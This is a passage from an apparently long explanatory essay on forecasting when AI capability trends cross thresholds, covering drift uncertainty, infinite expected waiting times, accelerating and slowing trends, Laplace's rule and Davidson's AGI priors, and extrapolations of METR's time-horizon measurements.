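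Measurement error around a fixed line can make the first recorded crossing come before the line reaches the threshold. If the line rises by 2 doublings a year and reaches the threshold in month 36, and each monthly reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the first reading above the threshold comes in month 34.5 on average. There is a 67% chance that at least one reading before month 36 is above the threshold. More frequent readings make the average date earlier still, because there are more chances that one will be high by chance. With quarterly readings, the average is month 36.8, which is later than the line's own crossing. If the threshold concerns true capability, these errors don't change when it is crossed, and a forecaster should wait for several readings before declaring a crossing.

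### Uncertainty about the trend itself

Now let the drift be unknown, with mean μ and standard deviation s. (In the switching example s was a probability.) After t years the shocks have contributed a variance of σ²t. An error in the drift, by contrast, repeats every year, so after t years it has grown t-fold and contributes s²t². The variance of the capability level at time t is

σ²t + s²t².

The two parts of the variance are equal when t = σ²/s², which is after 4 years if σ = 1 and s = 0.5. Uncertainty about the trend accounts for a fifth of the variance after one year and 71% after ten. The crossing time is therefore uncertain mainly because of random variation if the threshold is near, and mainly because the trend's true rate is unknown if it is distant.

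If a forecaster estimates the drift only from the last m yearly changes, s² is σ²/m and the crossover comes after m years. Uncertainty about the trend therefore outweighs future shocks once the forecast horizon is longer than the record behind the forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives the variance of the forecast error over τ years as the yearly variance multiplied by τ + τ²/m. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the multiplier is 30, compared with 10 if the drift were known. Farmer and Lafond add a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) because the forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shocks. With m = 5, this doubles the multiplier to 60.

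When a trend's parameters are known, forecast variance grows in proportion to the horizon for a random walk and stays bounded for noise around a fixed line. In *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, Sampson (1991) found that when the parameters are uncertain, variance grows with the square of the horizon in both models.

Shocks that tend to persist widen the forecast range further. Farmer and Lafond allow each year's change to include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. If θ = 0.5 and both the data record and the forecast horizon are long, the variance of the forecast error is about 1.8 times what it would be if changes of the same typical size were independent.

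Uncertainty about the drift also changes the yearly chances. The next table compares a known drift of μ = 2 with a normally distributed drift that has mean μ = 2 and standard deviation s = 1, the same mean and standard deviation as in the example of 1 or 3 doublings a year. Both cases keep a = 6 and σ = 1, and the uncertain case uses a formula from Aalen and Gjessing.

| Year | Crossed by year's end, drift known | Conditional yearly chance, drift known | Crossed by year's end, drift uncertain | Conditional yearly chance, drift uncertain |
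|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 56% | 51% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 88% | 72% | 70% | 36% |
| 5 | 97% | 79% | 79% | 30% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% | 92% | 12% |

The median crossing time is about 2.9 years whether the drift is known or uncertain. With a known drift, the chance of crossing in a given year, if the threshold hasn't been crossed before, keeps rising through the years shown. With an uncertain drift, that chance peaks in year 3 and then falls, because if the threshold is still uncrossed in year 5, growth is probably slow. Aalen and Gjessing show that when the drift is uncertain, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t².

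### Growth rates close to zero

In the uncertain case, the expected time is infinite because some paths never reach the threshold. A trend drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has a 2.3% chance of being negative, which makes the capability drift away from the threshold. Random shocks push some of those paths across anyway, but 1.9% of all paths never cross.

Even if negative growth is ruled out, the normal distribution gives drifts near zero enough weight to make the expected wait infinite. A drift of 0.01 doublings a year means an expected wait of 600 years, and a drift of 0.001 means 6,000. At a drift of exactly zero, the mean wait is infinite, as *On competing risk and degradation processes* notes, even though shocks alone would eventually carry the quantity across the threshold.

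*Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models* (Daly, Hess and Train, 2012) gives a test for which distributions of g make the mean of 1/g infinite. The paper studies how much travellers would pay to save time, which is also a ratio with an uncertain denominator. The mean is infinite whenever the probability density of g is above zero at g = 0, as it is for a normal distribution cut off at zero or a uniform distribution that starts there. The mean is finite if the density falls to zero fast enough as g approaches zero, as it does when g is lognormal (its logarithm is normally distributed), or if the density is zero throughout some interval around zero.

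So a minimum growth rate makes the expected time finite, but its value then matters. Take the normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, leave out the shocks, and discard all growth rates below a floor:

| Lowest growth rate allowed | Longest doubling time | Expected time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 10 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.01 a year | 100 years | 5.0 years | 3.0 years |
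| 0.001 a year | 1,000 years | 5.8 years | 3.0 years |

Each tenfold cut in the floor adds about nine months to the expected time, and no data could distinguish a doubling time of a century from one of a millennium. A floor is defensible if there is a reason for it, such as computing capacity already under construction. Otherwise the restricted mean is more informative. Without a floor, it is 4.5 years with a 20-year cut-off and 5.5 years with a 50-year cut-off.

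If the growth rate is lognormal, the expected time is finite without a floor. With a median of 2 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of the rate, the expected time is 3 × exp(0.5²/2), or 3.4 years. But this result depends on assuming that near-zero growth is extremely improbable, and a few years of data on rapid growth provide very little evidence about whether it is.

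Simulation can hide an infinite mean, because the average of a finite number of draws is always finite. Daly and colleagues showed this with ten runs of ten million draws each. For a triangular distribution whose inverse has a finite mean, the runs averaged 8.32 and differed from one another by about 0.01. For a uniform distribution starting at zero, whose inverse has an infinite mean, they averaged 60.23 with a standard deviation of 13.92 between runs. A single run would not have revealed the problem. Repeating a crossing-time simulation with different random numbers is an easy check, though stable results do not prove that a finite mean exists.

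The *Cauchy principal value* of the expected waiting time is finite even for an untruncated normal distribution, because the huge positive values of 1/g just above zero cancel the huge negative ones just below it. *The first negative moment in the sense of the Cauchy principal value* (Peng, 2008) sets out conditions under which it exists and applies it to lifetime data. For 6 doublings and a normal growth rate with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the principal value is 3.8 years. This figure is hard to interpret as a waiting time because it treats shrinkage as a negative wait that offsets the very long ones, when a capability that shrinks steadily would never cross the threshold.

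### Trends that speed up

The doubling time may itself change. Suppose the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before. The doublings then take D, rD, r²D and so on, and the first n of them take

D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months.

When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into D/(1 − r) months. With D = 4, this limit is 40 months at r = 0.90 and 80 months at r = 0.95.

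| Doublings to go | r = 0.90 | r = 0.95 | r = 1 (steady) | r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19 months | 21 months | 24 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 29 months | 37 months | 48 months | 64 months |
| 24 | 37 months | 57 months | 96 months | 178 months |
| No limit | 40 months | 80 months | never | never |

For a threshold six doublings away, r changes the forecast by a few months. At 24 doublings, it matters more than almost anything else in the forecast. Equal changes in r in either direction also have unequal effects. At 24 doublings, r = 0.95 shortens the wait by 39 months compared with steady growth, while r = 1.05 lengthens it by 82 months.

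At r = 0.90, the height of the threshold has little effect on when it is crossed. Every level, however high, is reached before month 40, and raising the threshold from 12 doublings to 24 adds only eight months. This is because, under the formula, the doubling time shrinks by 0.1 months every month until it reaches zero. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this kind of growth as hyperbolic and observes that real conditions typically slow it well before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve.

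One plausible limit on this growth is a minimum time for each round of improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers AI systems that increasingly do the research behind their own successors. As automation shortens each generation, growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. In the example with D = 4 and r = 0.90, a minimum of one month per doubling raises the time for 24 doublings only from 37 to 41 months. But 100 doublings would take almost ten years, instead of less than 40 months.

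A forecaster can check this type of forecast by running the formula backwards and comparing the result with the record. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the next will take 4 months, the one ten doublings earlier should have taken about 11.5 months. A forecaster who updates the model a year later has to start from the shortened doubling time, 2.8 months, because starting again from 4 months would postpone the acceleration by a year.

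### Slowdowns and sudden changes of slope

Growth can slow because the capability is approaching a ceiling. In a simple model, growth falls in proportion to the remaining room, so that with C doublings between today's level and the ceiling, and an initial rate g, the crossing time is

T = (C/g) × ln(C/(C − a)).

With a = 6 and g = 2, the wait is 4.2 years if the ceiling is 12 doublings away, 5.5 years if it is 8 away and 12.5 years if it is 6.1 away. If the ceiling is at or below the threshold, the crossing never happens. Early data are a poor guide to which case applies, because after two years the paths with ceilings at 8 and 12 differ by only a quarter of a doubling, well within the yearly shocks assumed above.

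Researchers still dispute this about AI. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time-horizon data and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. METR's own S-curve fit had put that point far in the future. Ge and colleagues present their result as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they offer no forecast of their own.

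A trend can also change suddenly, for example when funding runs out. If growth is 2 doublings a year for c years and 1 a year after that, a gap of 6 doublings takes 6 − c years to close, provided that c is at most 3. If the break occurs at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, the expected time is 3.4 years, compared with 3 years without a break. If the break is instead equally likely to halve or double the growth rate, the expected time is 3.1 years, because halving adds more time than doubling saves.

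It matters whether the trend breaks on a date or at a level of capability. A ban on exporting chips takes effect on a date, while running out of easy training data is closer to a break at a level, which a fast-growing capability reaches sooner. *Boundary crossing probabilities for diffusions with piecewise linear drifts* (2012) analyzes breaks at a level, using the example of wear that proceeds at different rates in different stages. It proposes estimating those rates from the averages and spreads of observed failure times.

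The most discussed possible break in the AI trend is slower growth in computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the time horizon as a product of training compute and better algorithms, and assume that algorithmic progress itself depends on investment in compute. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon's growth must be proportional to that of compute. In the model, if compute follows OpenAI's projection for itself, AI systems reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The model assumes that AI does not accelerate software progress without more compute, which would bring that date forward.

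When a trend is curved and also subject to random shocks, the crossing time rarely has a simple formula. Urdapilleta (2011), in *Survival probability and first-passage-time statistics of a Wiener process*, studies a drift that changes exponentially with time and obtains the solution only as a series of corrections, worked out explicitly up to the second. Forecasters usually simulate such cases.

### An uncertain threshold

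The level itself may be uncertain. Nobody knows, for instance, how long a task an AI system must be able to complete before it can run a research project unaided. Since T = a/g, an uncertain gap that is unrelated to growth leaves the expected time at the average gap multiplied by the average of 1/g. Only the spread increases. With a known drift, the variance of the crossing time becomes

E[a]σ²/μ³ + Var(a)/μ².

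If μ = 2, σ = 1 and the mean gap is 6 doublings, uncertainty in the gap with a standard deviation of 2 doublings raises the standard deviation of the crossing time from 0.87 to 1.32 years. More than half of the variance then comes from uncertainty about the threshold, which better measurement of the trend cannot remove. *On competing risk and degradation processes* derives the full distribution of the crossing time when the threshold is drawn from an exponential distribution. The result is a mixture of inverse Gaussians, one for each possible threshold.

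The expected wait also depends on the scale used for averaging. If a system can do one-hour tasks today and the required length is equally likely to be 16 or 256 hours, the gap is 4 or 8 doublings. At 2 doublings a year, the wait is 2 or 4 years, or 3 years on average. A forecaster who averages the task lengths first gets 136 hours, which is 7.1 doublings and a wait of 3.5 years.

The gap and the growth rate may also be related. This could easily happen if a single unknown, such as the difficulty of long tasks, both slows progress and raises the level required. If the slow world, with 1 doubling a year, needs 8 doublings, and the fast world, with 3 a year, needs only 4, the expected time is 4.7 years, compared with 4 if the gap and the rate were independent.

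Lee and Whitmore note that a threshold can also move over time. The threshold "better than the best human experts" rises if experts improve by using AI tools. When the threshold rises by half a doubling a year, steady growth of 2 doublings a year closes a gap of 6 doublings in 4 years instead of 3. If growth is equally likely to be 1 or 3 doublings a year, the expected time rises from 4 years to 7.2, because the slow case now closes the gap at only half a doubling a year.

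### Wear and failure in machines

Reliability engineers solve the same problem for performance that declines instead of improving. They predict when a product will be worn enough to count as failed. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tyre tread that wears below a safe depth. In one of the paper's data sets, 15 telecommunications lasers need more and more current to keep their light output constant, and a laser counts as failed when the increase reaches 10%. Engineers can fit a curve to each unit's measurements and extend it to the threshold to predict failure times before most units have failed. Clark and colleagues warn that different thresholds on the same paths can produce failure times "with wildly different properties".

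The usual model gives each unit its own wear rate, which corresponds to the uncertain drift above and is drawn from a distribution for the whole population. Clark and colleagues report that engineers usually assume this distribution is normal. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) still does so, adding a Wiener process for variation over time. In principle, a normal distribution makes the mean lifetime infinite because it allows negative rates. This matters little when the average rate is five standard deviations above zero, since the probability of a negative rate is then about one in 3.5 million. Growth rates in technology forecasts are seldom that certain. For the lasers, the failure-time formula in Clark and colleagues' paper corresponds to a lognormal wear rate, which cannot be negative and makes the failure time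 lognormal too.

Engineers who monitor machines with sensors need a mean remaining life to schedule maintenance. *Real-Time Estimation of Mean Remaining Life Using Sensor-Based Degradation Models* (Elwany and Gebraeel, 2009) deals with remaining-life distributions whose means do not exist. It substitutes the inverse Gaussian mean and proves that this is a lower limit, by the same inequality that makes 3 years too short when growth is 1 or 3 doublings a year. Underestimating a bearing's life is safe for maintenance, but a company that borrows money against the arrival of a capability would rather overestimate the time until it arrives.

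Clark and colleagues compare two ways to model deviations from the path. They recommend treating deviations as measurement error in most cases because these models are flexible, but the confidence bands can be too narrow when the deviations are large. Models with accumulating shocks capture that uncertainty better, but their results can be biased if they assume the wrong shape for the average trend. This bias is a serious risk in technology forecasting, because forecasters usually disagree about the trend's shape.

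Engineers also update each unit's forecast as readings come in. A forecaster can do the same for a capability with an uncertain drift. Suppose the forecaster starts with a normal distribution for the drift, with a mean of 2 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 1, and yearly shocks also have a standard deviation of 1. If the capability gains only 2 doublings in the first two years, the estimated drift falls from 2 to 1.33 doublings a year. The remaining four doublings would take 3 more years at that rate. If the drift were known to be 2, the forecaster would attribute the slow start to chance and expect to wait only 2 more years.

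A factory has many units, so engineers can see how much wear rates vary. Even then, the variation can be hard to estimate from crossing times alone. Aalen and Gjessing fitted the model with uncertain drift to the survival times of 193 patients with throat cancer and estimated the variance of the drift at 0.061, with a standard error of 0.080, so the data were compatible with no variation. A forecaster of AI capability has only one history of progress and no population to compare it with. The forecaster can use the length of that history to get a value for s through σ²/m, but only by assuming that the underlying growth rate has been constant and will remain so.

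## Estimates from a record of years without success

For many thresholds, forecasters have no measured trend to extend. In 1990, for instance, nobody had a way to measure progress towards AGI. The only firm fact was that researchers had been trying since the 1950s without success. A forecaster can still estimate a crossing time from a record of years without success, but the estimate depends heavily on what the forecaster believed before the record began.

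### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the *rule of succession*, also applies to an event that has never happened.

Suppose the chance of success, p, is the same every year but unknown, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). The probability that the next year also fails, given n failures so far, is the second divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(n + 2). Zabell (1989), in a history of this result, known as the rule of succession, argues that the infinite element in such derivations is unnecessary and can mislead, and starts from a finite version instead.

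The fullest application to AI is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson counts 64 years without AGI from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, to 2020. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

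Davidson rejects this estimate because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which nobody should have believed in 1956. The error shrinks as failures accumulate, but it still inflates the later estimates. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he compares the rule to guessing that a building finished a month ago will stand for about another month. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* attributes the problem to the assumption that p is uniformly distributed. This makes a value between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed.

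The rule also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade is one trial, the chance of a second quiet decade is 2/3. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 11/21, or 52%. As the intervals get shorter, the chance approaches one half. They recommend using this limit, in which the probability of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, is

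1/(1 + t/T).

This removes the arbitrary unit but is still too optimistic at the start. After one month of research, the formula gives a 92% chance of success within the following year. After 64 years, it gives a 20% chance within 16 years, almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives with yearly trials. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does badly when success is likely to take a long time and the record is short, and they refer readers to methods like Davidson's.

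### A lower chance in the first year

Davidson's remedy is to choose the first year's chance of success, 1/m, from outside evidence. After n failed years, the chance becomes 1/(m + n). Laplace's rule is the case m = 2, and using a larger m is equivalent to adding m − 2 imaginary failures to the record. Setting m = 300, for example, gives the same estimates as applying Laplace's rule with 298 extra failures. This also solves the problem of units, because a forecaster who switches from years to months will choose a first-month chance about twelve times smaller.

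The probability of getting through the next year without a crossing is (m + n − 1)/(m + n). For the year after that, it is (m + n)/(m + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, each denominator cancels the next numerator, and the survival probability over k more years is

S(k) = (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1).

With m = 300 and n = 64, the probability of no crossing within the next k years is 363/(363 + k). The chance of a crossing within 16 years is 4.2%, and the median time is 363 years. The expected time is infinite, even though a crossing is certain eventually, because the survival probabilities shrink only in proportion to 1/k for large k, and the sum of such terms grows without limit. The sum grows slowly, so the restricted mean is 88 years with a cut-off of 100 years, 481 with 1,000 and 1,217 with 10,000.

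If the yearly chance were instead known to be 1/364, the chance of success within 16 years would be 4.3%, nearly the same as in the uncertain forecast. But the median would be about 252 years and the expected time 364 years. The forecasts differ because every year shares the same unknown p, which makes the years dependent, as in the two-world example. After another 363 failures, the uncertain forecaster would lower the yearly chance to 1/727, while the known chance would still be 1/364.

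The more confident the forecaster was in the first-year chance, the more slowly failures should lower the estimate. Davidson expresses this confidence as a number of "virtual successes", v, with a higher v meaning more confidence. The chance after n failures is then 1/(m + n/v). The formulas above use v = 1. The table keeps m = 300 and n = 64.

| Virtual successes | Chance within 16 years | Median time | Expected time |
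|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 640 years | infinite |
| 1 | 4.2% | 363 years | infinite |
| 2 | 4.7% | 274 years | 663 years |
| 10 | 5.1% | 220 years | 340 years |

Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. He argues that if the first-year chance is 1/100, cutting it to 1/600 after 50 failures, as v = 0.1 requires, would be an overreaction, and cutting it only to 1/110 after 100 failures, as v = 10 requires, would be too stubborn. He concludes that the choice within his range matters little, which is true for the chance of success by 2036. But v matters a great deal for the expected time, which is finite only when v is above 1.

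### Davidson's estimates for AGI

Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He estimates the chance of success in the first year from four groups of comparable cases.

He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allows for the failures the list leaves out. From this group, his cautious estimate of the first-year chance is 1/300 and his optimistic one is 1/50. Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. If the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions are the only two examples, and such changes are more likely when technology is advancing quickly, the first-year chance should be below about 1/130. He also caps the figure at 1/100, because giving a high chance to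 each of the other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 would imply far more breakthroughs than anyone expects. Finally, notable mathematical conjectures had been solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, but he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. This choice affects the result more than any other input. With calendar years as trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.5% at the bottom of the range and 8.9% at the top.

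Counting calendar years ignores how much research happens in each one. Davidson also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in all the AI research done so far. Percentages allow for diminishing returns, and they suit a forecaster who is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. He sets one trial at about 4.3%, the yearly growth rate of US research as a whole between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers was growing by about 11% a year, so each year counts as roughly 2.6 trials. This raises the number of failures by 2020 from 64 to about 164, but it also raises the number of further trials by 2036 from 16 to 41. The estimated chance of success by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

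For computing power, Davidson assumes that a 1% increase in research is equivalent to about a 5% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. He bases this on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. A 20% increase in computation then counts as roughly one trial. About 220 such trials separate a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. If the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 million, another 40 or so trials would have taken place by then, giving a 7% chance of success by that year. If it cost $100 billion, there would have been about 80 more trials and the chance would be 13%.

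Steady growth in research or computing raises the chance of success in every year, but the chance does not increase over time, because the number of trials a year stays the same while each failure lowers the chance per trial. The yearly chance rises only if growth speeds up enough to outweigh this effect, as in the $100 billion case, where the average of 3.5 trials a year before 2020 rises to 5 a year afterwards.

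Davidson also tries setting the chance per unit of computation by assuming that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, or as much as all nervous systems performed during evolution. These versions give higher figures, and including them brings his central estimate for computing to 15%.

| Unit of a trial | Low | Central | High |
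|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year, by 2036 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort, by 2036 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power, by 2036 | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined, by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| All combined, by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The combined central estimate puts the median arrival date for AGI after 2100. It also gives an initial 10% weight to AGI being impossible, so the expected time is infinite.

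### When to start counting

The record needs a starting date, and several are defensible. Davidson mainly uses 1956 but also considers 2000, roughly when a very large project could first afford computing power comparable to a human brain's. Someone could also start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, with one trial per calendar year.

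| First-year chance | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 43% | 20% | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 more than doubles the estimate under Laplace's rule but hardly changes it when the first-year chance is 1/300, because a forecaster who already expected a long wait learns little from 44 extra years of failure. Starting in 5000 BC changes the result whatever the first-year chance, but Davidson replies that a year in ancient Mesopotamia should count for less than a year today. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to between 139 and 220 modern years. The estimate for a first-year chance of 1/300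 then falls only from 4.2% to about 3%.

In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson recommends averaging over several plausible starting dates when none is obvious. He also accepts the plain rule when the record is much longer than m. His example is the survival of Christianity, since the main reason to expect it to last is that it has already lasted so long.

### Years in which success was impossible

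A more basic objection is that the chance of success was never constant. No amount of effort in ancient Greece would have produced an electric light bulb, and no research group could have built AGI in 1957. Yet the formula gives the first year the highest chance of success.

Davidson tests this with models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each of unknown difficulty. The yearly chance of completing them all starts close to zero, rises for decades and then slowly declines. He adjusts the difficulty so that the chance of success within the first 100 years matches the original model. If the original model's first-year chance is 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Early failure is nearly certain in these models, so it is weaker evidence against success now. Requiring the achievements in a fixed order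 has a similar but stronger effect. After about 50 years, the yearly chance in that version is within a factor of two of the original.

This reply assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how much remains to be done. The models assume only that at least one achievement is still missing, and that one could be the last. A forecaster who knew in 2020 that several hard steps remained should have given a lower probability. An academic who reviewed the study for Open Philanthropy thought Davidson had paid too little attention to this problem. The reviewer argued that if AGI takes three breakthroughs, the forecaster has to recalculate the inputs after each one.

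### Averaging over several rules

Nobody knows the right first-year chance or the right unit for counting trials, so Davidson gives each candidate rule an initial weight and updates the weights as failures accumulate. In one example, rules with first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight. By 2020 their weights are 7%, 36% and 56%. The 1/10 rule loses the most weight because it implied an 88% chance of AGI by then. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4% with the revised weights, compared with 9.5% if the weights stay equal.

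The same procedure can include the possibility that AGI is impossible. If that possibility starts with a 20% weight, the failures up to 2020 raise the weight to only 23% when the alternative is a first-year chance of 1/300, but to 67% when the alternative is 1/10. A higher first-year chance can therefore lead to a lower forecast. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.9% for a first-year chance of 1/50 but 5.9% for 1/10.

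The same reviewer objected to merging the rules into a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, although we are far more confident in that figure for the first. The reviewer would have kept the whole set of probabilities, with their weights, and chosen actions that limit the worst regret.

In his reply, Davidson gives an example in which the two approaches disagree. Investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. On four of five equally weighted views, AGI is far off. The expected payoff of investing is therefore 0.6, which is less than 1, so a forecaster who maximises expected payoff does not invest. But the largest possible regret is 2 for not investing and 1 for investing, so a cautious forecaster who minimises the largest possible regret invests.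 Davidson accepts that the single figure suits only people who maximise expected payoff, and says that comparing decision rules would have required a much larger project.

Calculating an expected time requires some averaging of this kind, but the objection is a good reason to publish the separate results alongside the combined one, especially when one rule has an infinite mean, which makes the combined mean infinite too.

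### What the record leaves out

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly figures for research and computing, plus the news that AGI had not arrived. He asks what that person should believe about when it will arrive. His estimates therefore deliberately leave out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021, he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI was then so far from AGI. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2028, his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 roughly halved.

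The evidence these estimates omit now suggests an earlier crossing. By 2026, the best models could complete programming tasks so long that METR's tests no longer measured them reliably. For a threshold close to Davidson's, Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 63% chance of a crossing by January 2033. Davidson's estimate was 8% by the end of 2036, or 18% at the top of his range.

The calendar-year formula does not account for any of this. If no system meets Davidson's definition by the end of 2026, n rises from 64 to 70 and the chance by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, mostly because fewer years remain. His estimates for AGI are therefore out of date as forecasts. His conclusion about the years of failure still holds, because with m = 300, six more of them lower the next year's chance only from 1/364 to 1/370. Seventy years without AGI are weak evidence that it is still far away, so a forecaster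 who puts the chance by 2036 at 1% must have some other reason.

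## Estimates from trends in measured AI performance

Forecasters who use the evidence Davidson left out mostly start from METR's time horizon, because it expresses ability as task length. A threshold such as "a month of work" is then on the same scale as the measurements, so the formula T = a/g gives a crossing date.

### From timed experts to a date

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks from software engineering and related fields. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the lengths of 21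 tasks for which they had no human times.

Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. The researchers fitted a curve for each system:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length in human time. The fit finds h, the length at which the probability is 50%, and β, which determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons, 137 minutes and 25 minutes, correspond to a β of about 0.8, so its predicted chance on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon is 36%.

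Success on individual tasks follows the curve only loosely. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for the tasks, and a system that succeeds at them typically finishes several times faster.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The slope gives the doubling time D. If the horizon is h today, it reaches length L after a time of D × log₂(L/h). For 12 leading systems released between 2019 and 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

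The time horizon would have to double 6.5 times from o3's level to reach one work month, which the paper counts as 167 hours. At 207 days per doubling, it would get there in December 2028. The fitted line gives a later date because o3's horizon was above the line. The paper's own range for when AI can do month-long tasks is mid-2028 to mid-2031.

### Revisions of the doubling time

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had timed only 5 of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the models were the same in both calculations. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the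 trend line steeper.

The choice of starting year matters even more. This table starts from 320 minutes, the revised horizon of Anthropic's November 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5, and extends it at each of METR's doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

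The dates are 17 months apart, and the data alone cannot show which line to use. The longest record has the most information if the pace has been constant, but it uses GPT-2 and GPT-3 to predict systems that work very differently. The shortest record describes the recent pace, but it includes so few models that METR gives no interval.

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. Kinniment and colleagues published the next update in November, with tasks that should take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), crediting The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

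A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between January's figures for models released since 2023 and since 2024. The update therefore supports the faster pace of recent years but is not evidence of a further speed-up during 2026.

If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, a work month was 2.1 doublings away. The trend would reach it around April 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or around October 2027 if it doubles every 196 days. A work year of 2,000 hours was 5.6 doublings away, so the trend would reach it around May 2028 at the faster rate or September 2029 at the slower one. The gap between the two dates grows from 6 months to 16 because an error in the doubling time accumulates with every doubling.

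### Errors in hours and errors in months

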